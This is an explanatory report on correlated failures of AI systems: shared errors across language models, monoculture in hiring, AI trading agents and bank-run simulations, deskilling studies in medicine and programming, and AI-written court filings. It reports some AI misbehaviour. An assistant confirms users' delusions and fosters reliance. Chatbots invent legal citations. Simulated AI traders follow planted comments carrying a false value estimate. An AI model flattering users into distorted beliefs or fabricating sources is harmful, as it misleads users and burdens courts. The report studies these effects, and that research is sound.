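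A newer test supports a smaller but real effect. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested 38 models on ten sets of questions, asking each question five times. It used the other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong option was. After adjusting for this, it found that pairs of models still gave the same wrong answer more often than expected, with an average score of about 0.14, where 0 is chance. This score is not directly comparable with CAPA because it leaves out cases in which both models were right. The test did not adjust for how often models got each question wrong, so difficulty may explain part of the 0.14.

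Tieman and Markou also compared the models' ordinary writing, using file compression to detect shared patterns. The pairs whose writing differed most scored 0.09 for shared errors, while the pairs whose writing was most similar scored 0.17. A buyer might use such a test to choose a backup, although they have not yet shown that combining dissimilar models makes a system more reliable.

### How many opinions is a group of models worth?

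If N models' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the group is worth roughly this many independent opinions:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models. At that correlation, 30 models provide only as much information as about 1.65 independent estimates, compared with 30 if their errors were uncorrelated. Adding models would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent estimates can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, or about 1.7. Errors were not clearly more alike among models from the same family.

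Other tasks give similar results. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine AI judges were equivalent to about two independent ones and that the panel did no better than its best member. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models sorting software packages were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. Copies of one model add even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies in a forecasting market were equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters, and the market was right 68% of the time, compared with 70% for a single agent.

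Software provides a more practical test, because programmers can run two versions of a program and see whether they fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than independent programs would have, and combining five programs by majority vote gave less than half the expected gain in reliability. A classic experiment by Knight and Leveson found that programs written separately by people also tended to fail on the same inputs.

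A second system can still help when its errors are correlated with the first's. Suppose two systems are each wrong in 5% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.25% of cases. With a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in about 2.6%, which is about ten times the rate for independent errors but about half the rate for one system alone.

A single correlation can also hide whether AI systems share the errors that matter most. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) recommends measuring errors on good and bad cases separately. Two AI reviewers might share most of their false alarms but few of their missed dangers, or the reverse.

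### When a better algorithm leads to worse decisions

The theory behind this research concerns *monoculture*, the use of a shared algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a shared algorithm can do harm even in normal conditions, and even if it is more accurate than the methods it replaces. People usually worry instead that it will fail everywhere when conditions change.

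In one model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm can use its own managers' ranking of the candidates, which is independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three people apply and only one is any good. Each firm's managers rank the good candidate first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. The algorithm is slightly better, at 52%, 30% and 18%. A firm's chance of hiring the good candidate is then:

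| | Other firm uses managers | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses managers | 41.25% | 40.60% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 42.75% | 41.00% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whether or not the other firm uses it. But when both use it, each has a 41% chance of hiring the good candidate, slightly lower than when both rely on managers. If the algorithm ranks the good candidate last, both firms miss out. If the firms had relied on independent managers, the second might have hired the good candidate after the first made a mistake.

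The loss in this example is tiny. It disappears if the algorithm ranks the good candidate first more than 52.5% of the time and still ranks that candidate second 30% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under fairly general conditions, there is always some more accurate algorithm that causes such a loss, but they don't show that the loss is large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture in that model does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

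The average quality of hiring can also hide harm to particular people. Someone whom one firm wrongly rejects can normally apply to another, but that helps only if the second firm judges differently. Bommasani and colleagues studied this problem in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), which *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites as evidence that systems with shared components tend to exclude the same people.

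Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms had ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview from any firm. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If every firm had used the same model, 75% would have got none, because all the firms would have interviewed the same quarter.

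Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, though. When Kim and colleagues also simulated which jobs applicants accepted, those who found work got jobs they liked better under monoculture, because the people every firm wanted could choose among several offers. Firms also hired better people with the newest models than with randomly chosen ones, even though the newest models' errors were more alike.

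### Markets and bank runs with AI agents

Unlike hiring decisions, which can go wrong one at a time, each decision in a financial market changes conditions for everyone else. Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025) reports a warning from Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, that generative AI could lead to "herding behavior and the concentration of risk".

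*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve paper, found that language models herded less than people had in classic experiments on herding. In these experiments, an investor might have private information that an asset is worth buying but see others selling it. The models relied mainly on their private information, which could mean fewer price bubbles. But Hansen and Lee could get the models to herd when herding was profitable by explicitly guiding them to maximise profit.

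Other simulations are less reassuring. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), AI traders showed known human biases, such as expecting recent price trends to continue, and acted on their expectations more consistently than people do. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that behaviour in its simulated markets varied so much that it was hard to predict whether a bubble would form.

The kind of AI also matters. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Leonello and colleagues simulated a fund whose investors can withdraw early for a small, certain payment or wait for a possibly larger one. Early withdrawals force the fund to sell assets at a loss, which leaves less for those who wait. Some of the simulated investors used *Q-learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which action pays best. Others were language models that read a description of the situation and reasoned about it.

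When there was a risk that waiting would pay nothing, the Q-learning investors withdrew too often and did so together. Sophia Kazinnik, one of the researchers, explains in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025) that an occasional payment of zero can train the program to treat waiting as a bad choice even when it is better on average. The language models' choices were closer to what economic theory recommends. The models also made different predictions about what the others would do, so some withdrew while others in the same situation stayed. This made the outcome harder to predict but a mass withdrawal less likely.

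Danielsson and Uthemann's model showed how AI traders could make runs more likely by exiting more reliably than people. In *Ex Machina*, the danger comes from what the investors have learned, so better training could reduce it, and changing the market's rules may also help. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) tested seven leading language models in simulated bank runs, debt renewals and crowdfunding. Failures occurred across the models, and the successful remedies got enough agents to commit early, before the problem became self-reinforcing. The same remedy helped some models much more than others.

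*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) connects these market experiments to the research on shared errors. The researchers gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each decision that responded to a gap between price and true value. The remainder was more similar among more capable models, whether or not they came from the same company. However many models were averaged, about half the variance of a single model's remainder would have been left. The comparison used 21 pairs drawn from only seven models, so the evidence is weaker than the number of pairs suggests.

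Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which an asset's true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. The price stayed closer to the true value with AI traders in the market than with only random traders. In another version, every AI trader received eight comments per round saying that the official estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. When the value rose to $120, the comments implied that it was still below $100, so many traders sold when they should have bought. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders.

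The agreement that had kept prices accurate now spread a mistake. But the comments also included an instruction to use the lower estimate, so the experiment partly tested whether the traders would follow instructions. Each market contained only one AI model, so the experiment can't show whether a mix of models would have done better. Real markets have many assets, as well as human traders who might profit by betting against the error.

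### From shared errors to simultaneous failure

Services that tend to make the same mistakes will fail on the same day only if they all face the same difficulty at once. Suppose ten hospitals use models that misread the same rare type of scan. If each hospital sees one such scan a year, on different days, the models make ten separate errors. A new disease or a change to the scanners could make all the hospitals' models fail at once. In the simulated market, the false comments were the shared difficulty.

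Organisations also use models in different ways. One hospital's system might consult local guidelines, while another's might compare a scan with the patient's earlier ones. Rewording the instructions probably isn't enough to make models independent, since *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found similar results across prompts. But Tieman and Markou point out that tools, memory and communication between agents could reduce or increase the similarity between models, though they tested none of these.

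Systems may also look alike without making the same mistakes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) studied code that people submitted to programming contests from 2019 to mid-2026. Contestants increasingly used 42 as the starting number for random calculations. The number is a programmers' joke taken from a Douglas Adams novel, and AI assistants probably reinforced its use. Burtch argues that code can look more alike even when the underlying approaches don't converge, and only a shared approach is likely to cause shared failures.

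Human checks could make the biggest difference. If the staff at each of ten hospitals independently have an even chance of noticing a shared error, the chance that nobody notices is one in 1,024. If a hospital that notices can quickly warn the others, the error may not last long. But the checks may not be independent. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment often accepted wrong suggestions, and staff who all trained with the same tool might overlook the same errors. A warning also helps only if someone receives it and acts.

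Researchers could test this directly by sending the same unusual case to several hospitals, letting each use its normal software and staff, and counting how many made the same mistake. Repeating the test over several years would show whether the hospitals were becoming more alike. None of the experiments described here did this.

Outages are a separate problem from shared mistakes. An outage at a data centre will stop all the models running there, even if their errors are completely different, but it may not stop copies of those models running in other data centres.

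### One good system or many worse ones

A shared system may still be the better choice if it fails much less often. A large supplier can do more testing and make repairs faster than ten small ones. If a shared tool makes an error in 1% of cases and the separate tools it replaces made errors in 4%, patients are safer on an ordinary day. But as in the ten-services calculation, the average can be good even if many services fail together on more days. Which arrangement is better depends partly on whether the city can cope with such a day.

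*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) goes further and argues that one shared system can make decisions as good as, or better than, those of many separate systems. The shared system could combine the judgements of many algorithms and give everyone the result. In the paper's hiring simulations, this combined system did best, separate algorithms did almost as well, and a single algorithm used by everyone did worst.

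The advantage of combining judgements depends on having many independent ones. Current language models seem to provide few, if nine model judges are worth only about two independent judges. Combining judgements also doesn't keep the system running during an outage. The theoretical work on hiring mostly compares average results in normal conditions, so it provides little evidence about a sudden shock or the recovery from one.

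There may be ways to add variety without losing accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* describes research showing that, for many tasks, several equally accurate models make different predictions about the same person. A hospital could also normally use the best shared system and keep a simpler, unrelated method for when that system fails. The backup might be worth having even if it is less accurate, provided that staff practise using it.

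## Field studies of dependence in clinics, workplaces, markets and online communities

Most experiments on skill lasted an hour or less, and many tested students or online volunteers. Field studies observe people who use AI in their ordinary work, sometimes for months. But researchers seldom control who gets the AI or what else changes at the same time, so the results usually have more than one possible explanation.

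### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious growths on the screen during the examination. Doctors' performance is often measured by their *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres were in a randomised trial, and their equipment automatically turned the AI on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from AI-off days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had about 28 years' experience on average,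 and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The fall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while using such a system.

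However, Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the study. The centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the extra work could have tired the doctors or left them less time. But the study counted only diagnostic examinations, some of which presumably replaced screening ones, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less.

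A change in the patients seems a more serious problem. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection rates would be low both with and without AI. In the later period, the rate on days with AI was 25.3%, higher than on days without it but lower than before the AI arrived. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also suspects that differences between the patients remained after the adjustments. She notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were rushing.

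The fall was also uneven. The rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors, a difference that could easily be chance, and from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors. The centre with the highest initial rate had the largest fall, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that unusually high rates tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Advanced adenomas matter more for cancer, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

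In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpreted the findings differently, as "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise part of a task less when a tool reliably does it and pay more attention to the other parts. They argued that this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong, so they recommended regular practice with the AI off. Budzyń and two of his co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

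### A longer trial in Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The trial measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which is quicker to record than an adenoma because no laboratory test is needed.

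| Share of examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed clearly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Among the less experienced doctors, the apparent gain from 31.9% to 36.3% disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor performed each examination.

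The trial doesn't rule out a loss, though. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows a final rate of about 23% to 31%, so their rate could have fallen nearly as much as the one in Poland. By the last phase, the less experienced doctors had been in the study an average of about 17 months longer than in the first. They might have improved in that time without any AI, so a stable result could mean that they learned less than they otherwise would have. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

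Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If both results are correct, using AI may change doctors' habits in a way that wears off once they stop. That would be a lapse of attention more than a loss of skill. It would still matter in a sudden outage, because doctors would be used to having the AI. The Polish result is therefore more relevant to the first days of an outage, and the Norwegian one to the following months.

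A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors at one centre for three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, reports that detection without AI did not decline, and that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. However, the research team included developers of the AI system, and doctors may improve over three years for many reasons other than AI. Together, the three studies leave it uncertain whether AI lowers doctors' unaided performance in colonoscopy.

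### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Hospitals usually choose when to introduce AI, and their timing may be related to how well they were doing. A sudden ban avoids this problem because users do not choose its timing. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the start of April 2023 and lifted the ban about four weeks later.

Two groups of researchers used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, a website where people store code and work on it together. Both used a method called *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in Italy with the change in similar countries over the same dates. If, for example, output had fallen by 8% in Italy and 2% in France, they would have attributed the extra six percentage points to the ban, assuming that output would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both countries.

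Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared more than 36,000 programmers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before Italy's ban on ChatGPT and the four after it. Less experienced Italian programmers were about 10% more likely to record some output on each of the first two working days of the ban, and the quality of their work rose. The effect then shrank. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before, although they did slightly less routine work, such as debugging. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing down beginners, who found them harder to notice and correct.

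In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same ban. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it ended. Losing ChatGPT reduced programmers' productivity by 6.4%, and beginners had benefited most from having it.

The length of the studies may explain part of the difference. In the first four days, programmers could finish work they had already started and might have missed ChatGPT only when they reached a new problem. The studies also measured output differently, with Kreitmeir and Raschky recording whether a person did anything productive on a given day and Bonabi and colleagues counting new projects and changes to code. A programmer who was active on more days but got less done would score higher on the first measure and lower on the second.

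Bonabi and colleagues also report that the ban reduced "skill acquisition" by 8.4%, but they measured skill by whether people used programming languages that were new to them. Someone who writes in a new language with ChatGPT's help may be unable to write in it alone, so this result does not necessarily conflict with the experiment in which programmers learned less about a new library when they had AI.

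Neither study shows dependence in the sense of being unable to do a task adequately without AI. A loss of 6.4% is modest, and ChatGPT had been public for only about four months, which left little time for anyone to become dependent. Programmers could also use other AI tools, including GitHub Copilot, or get around the ban by disguising their location.

Investors may have expected worse. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that during the ban, the shares of Italian firms with more exposure to the technology fell by about 9% relative to those of less exposed firms. This is evidence of what investors believed about the firms' future, perhaps including a fear of stricter regulation, but it does not show that the firms' work had suffered.

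### Trading when ChatGPT goes down

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that trading in US shares fell during ChatGPT outages. They studied eight outages between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours. Two articles from their university differ on the size of the fall. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* gives about 10% of average volume, and Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market* gives about 6%.

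Chong reports that trading did not fall noticeably until about 30 minutes into a ChatGPT outage, which suggests that investors were using the chatbot to interpret information rather than to place orders. The fall was larger for companies that had just released news, and larger among professional investors than among private individuals.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examines private investors' trading during 21 outages in 2023 and 2024. It compares each five-minute interval of an outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days, for the same share. This controls for time-of-day patterns and lasting differences between companies. Trading volume fell by 5.6% during the outages. The fall remained after excluding days with company news or major economic announcements, and a placebo test found no significant effect.

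The paper also found that share prices moved together less during ChatGPT outages. The strongest common pattern in the market explained 11.4% of price movements during outages, compared with 17.0% at normal times. Market-wide volatility fell by 27.5%, more than twice as much as company-specific volatility. The paper concludes that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs more alike, so their mistakes add up instead of cancelling out.

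This is the field evidence closest to the worry about correlated failure, but there is another possible explanation. Cheng and colleagues also found that during outages prices varied less and trades moved prices less. They interpret this as a sign that fewer well-informed people were trading, and they found that AI-assisted trading makes share prices more informative in the long run. Their account therefore treats many of the missing trades as containing useful information, whereas He's treats them mostly as shared overreaction.

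The study tries to tell whether private investors sell for good reasons or overreact by checking what prices did next. The price should stay down in the first case and recover in the second. Prices showed signs of recovery after synchronised selling when ChatGPT was available, but several of the estimates are only weakly significant, and there is no similarly clear pattern for buying. The study also has no records of what anyone asked ChatGPT or of how individual users traded.

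Both accounts could be right at different levels of use. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* presents a model in which AI first makes a market more efficient by spreading information, then less efficient as more traders make the same errors. Its data on US shares fit this pattern, with the gains peaking about ten and a half months after ChatGPT's launch. Cheng similarly warns in Lee's article that if nearly everyone relied on a single tool, there would "only be one voice in the market". He is less worried about outages, because large institutions use several AI tools and can switch.

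### What a short interruption can't reveal

A fall in activity during an outage shows that people were using the tool, but it is weaker evidence that they could not manage without it. A trader who waits an hour for ChatGPT to come back looks the same in the data as one who can no longer read a company's accounts. Outage data overstate dependence when people choose to wait, and understate dependence on AI when people switch to another chatbot.

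It also matters whether a study starts before or after people begin using AI. Suppose an insurance clerk handled 100 claims a day before she had AI and now handles 120 with it. If she handles 100 during an outage, she has lost only the AI's help. If she handles 80, she has probably lost some of her own ability as well. A study that began after the AI arrived would record a fall from 120 in both cases, but couldn't show how much of it was due to lost skill. The colonoscopy studies can help show this because they measured doctors' performance before the doctors had AI.

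Researchers could learn more by comparing similar outages several years apart. If people who had used AI for longer lost more of their output each time, dependence might be growing. But AI also gets better and takes on more of the work, so later outages would reduce output more even if nobody's skills had declined. It would therefore help to know whether people performed worse during outages than they did before they had AI.

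### Fewer beginners, and later fewer experts

A profession can lose skills if employers stop hiring the beginners who would have become its experts, even if its current workers forget nothing. The best-known evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), which used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. In the August 2025 version, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The falls were concentrated in jobs where AI tends to replace tasks instead of helping people do them.

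Interest rates also rose in the same years, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues dealt with this partly by comparing workers within the same firm, so that shocks to the whole firm would cancel out. This doesn't remove shocks that affect only some jobs, as when a firm has too many junior programmers but the right number of junior accountants.

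Broader studies found smaller effects. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that it had found no clear disruption to the mix of occupations in the United States since ChatGPT's release. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), using Danish records, found almost no effect on pay or hours in occupations exposed to chatbots. These results do not necessarily contradict the payroll study, because an average across all workers could hide a fall among people in their early twenties in a few occupations.

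If the decline is real and lasts, its effect on resilience would come late. Suppose a profession hires 100 beginners a year, who become experts after ten years and retire twenty years later. It has 2,000 experts. If it starts hiring only 80 a year, it will still have 2,000 experts a decade later, but the number will then fall by 20 a year until it reaches 1,600. Beginners hired in response to a shortage would need ten years to become experts. By then, AI might do so much of the work that 1,600 experts are enough on an ordinary day, though perhaps not during a long outage.

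### Public answers on Stack Overflow

Programmers used to post many of their problems on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site where anyone could find and correct the answers. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, estimated that activity there fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. They compared the site with Russian and Chinese equivalents, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. They needed this comparison because activity on Stack Overflow was already falling before ChatGPT.

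How much this matters depends on which questions disappeared. If people only stopped asking things the site had already answered, the public lost little. Bonabi and colleagues cite Quinn and Gutt, who found that questions on one knowledge-sharing site became more complex after ChatGPT arrived, which would fit this explanation. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that the decline was not limited to duplicate, poor or beginner-level posts.

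In 2023, a private answer from a chatbot often served the person who asked less well than a public one. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a study by Kabir and colleagues in which ChatGPT answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly, and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Current models are much more accurate, so their answers may serve that person just as well, but the answers still usually stay in a private conversation. If a programmer and a chatbot solve a new problem together, the next person with that problem may have to solve it again.

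Some of the sharing may have moved elsewhere. Bonabi and colleagues found that activity that spreads knowledge on GitHub, such as reviewing other people's code and discussing faults, was 9.6% higher after Italy restored access to ChatGPT. Burtch and colleagues, whose work they cite, found fewer questions on Stack Overflow but no such effect on Reddit, a general discussion site. These studies count contributions, not how much anyone learned from them. They support one step in the knowledge-collapse model, in which people contribute less to shared knowledge when AI helps them privately, but they don't show that programmers as a group now know less.

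### Handing over judgement

People can also rely on AI to form beliefs and make personal decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, during one week of December 2025. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic.

They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is not disempowered on this definition.

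A transcript seldom reveals what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality, as when the assistant confirms a delusion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorting value judgements or actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Signs of severe reliance, in which users appeared unable to function without the AI, also occurred in more than one in 10,000.

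The risk was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Some users asked for complete romantic messages, including when to send them, and apparently sent them unchanged. A few later expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs of actual distortion of users' beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of their actions in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it.

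The reported rates could also be too high. AI models rated the conversations, and more than 95% of their ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Estimates of rare events are especially sensitive to mistakes. If the models wrongly rated one in 2,000 ordinary conversations as severe reality distortion, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the reported rate. An initial filter that removed plainly irrelevant conversations should have reduced this problem.

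Sharma and colleagues argue that the effects compound, since someone who acts on a false belief may end up in a situation that reflects it. Their data give some support for this within single conversations. In most groups of conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion, the distortion grew as the conversation went on, often because the user kept building on the assistant's agreement. But the researchers could not follow people across conversations, so they could not tell whether anyone became less able to judge things alone.

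In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed over that year, so this is weak evidence of a trend. More worryingly, users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trained its assistant on such ratings could make the problem worse and would get few complaints about it.

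## Records from courts, journals and other institutions under strain

AI-written submissions to courts, scientific journals and public offices may affect people who need these institutions, even if they never use AI themselves. The work of writing a legal complaint or a research paper used to limit how many were submitted. A chatbot can now do much of that work in minutes, but a judge or reviewer still has to read the result.

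The effort of writing also helped reviewers judge a paper. Kostakos (2026) points out in *Ignore the Writing* that a polished paper used to show that its author had spent months on it, and that reviewers treated clear prose as a sign of clear thinking. Now that anyone can produce clear prose, reviewers have to judge the research without that clue, which takes longer.

An institution that receives more submissions than it can check has to let the queue grow, check less carefully, or make submitting harder.

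### Why a small rise can cause a long wait

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one official can check ten applications a week on average and that applications arrive at random. In a standard queueing model, the average time from arrival to decision, in weeks, is

1 / (capacity per week − arrivals per week)

| Applications per week | Average time to a decision | Average number in the office |
|---|---|---|
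| 8 | Half a week | 4 |
| 9 | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 weeks | 99 |

A rise from 8 to 9.5 applications a week, or 19%, makes people wait four times as long. The official needs spare time to catch up after a busy week, and the extra applications use up most of it. At 11 a week, the queue keeps growing, by about 52 applications a year.

Obviously worthless applications do less harm than plausible ones. If an official can reject a worthless application in a tenth of the usual time, ten of them add only as much work as one ordinary application. Applications good enough to need a full review take the most time, and AI is especially good at producing them.

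The official could also clear the queue by spending half as long on each application. Nobody would notice a delay, but more mistakes would get through, and some might go undetected for years.

### Invented citations in court

In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such fabrications. It held 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). It held more than 1,300 by April 2026 (heise online, *AI hallucinations in court*) and 2,334 by November.

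But the growth seems to have stopped. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports 462, 435 and 376 cases in the first three quarters of 2026, and 117 so far in the unfinished fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models. The recent counts will probably rise somewhat, because decisions can take months to reach the database. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the total leaves about 940 from earlier years, over 200 more than the database held at the end of 2025.

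The numbers are also small compared with the courts' workload. US federal district courts alone receive about 300,000 new civil suits a year, or 75,000 a quarter, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. Even if all 462 decisions in the busiest quarter had come from those courts, that would be one for every 160 or so new suits, and many came from state courts and other countries. Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered". However, his database can include only the inventions that a court noticed and wrote about.

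In Britain, barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) listed 100 cases by October 2026, some of them only suspected, compared with the two or three he knew of in February 2025. People without lawyers account for 64% of the entries and lawyers for 18%, but Lee warns that this doesn't show which group makes errors more often. That would require knowing how many documents each group filed.

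Invented cases are the easiest AI errors to catch, because anyone can look up whether a case exists. Hicks also describes mistakes that a judge can find only by reading closely, such as arguments that subtly hurt the client. A fall in invented citations therefore doesn't necessarily mean that checking has become much easier.

### More people suing without a lawyer

The larger change is in the number of people who represent themselves. Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) analysed more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) summarises their counts.

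| | Average, 2005–2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits by people without lawyers | About 23,000 a year | 31,478 | 41,490 |
| Share of all these civil suits | 11% | 14.5% | 16.8% |

Together, these figures imply that total suits in 2025 were roughly 18% above their earlier average. In the queue example, a rise of about that size quadrupled the wait, but only because the official was already busy. In a court with plenty of spare capacity, the wait would hardly change. The cases have also become more demanding. According to 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*, Shah and Levy found that each case now includes more motions, which are requests that a judge has to rule on.

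Several things suggest that AI caused much of the increase. The share had been steady for almost two decades before ChatGPT. The growth came in cases that rely on formulaic documents, such as consumer credit disputes, and not in complex ones such as patent suits. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 complaints from 2019 to 2026 through a detector of AI-written text. By the end of that period, about one complaint in five contained such text, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare*.

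Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* estimates almost the same rise, from 11.33% to 16.94%, using about 2.8 million filings. This is a useful check on the calculation, but it isn't independent evidence about the cause, because both studies cover largely the same federal suits.

Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil suits in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. Some of these plaintiffs would have sued anyway and written the complaint themselves, so AI-written text in a complaint doesn't show that AI caused the lawsuit.

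It is also unclear how much of this is harmful. Someone with a good claim and no money for a lawyer may now get a hearing for the first time. But ABA Journal cites research showing that self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, and MLex reports that AI has not made them more successful. If most of the new suits are hopeless, they delay other cases and help few of the people who file them. Counts of suits and motions can't settle the question, because they don't show whether judges now take longer or make more mistakes.

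### Reviewers who use AI

Scientific journals and conferences rely on *peer review*, in which other researchers, usually unpaid, judge a paper before publication. The AI conference NeurIPS received 9,467 papers in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. Interest in AI research explains much of that growth, but reviewers have to read the additional papers regardless of the cause.

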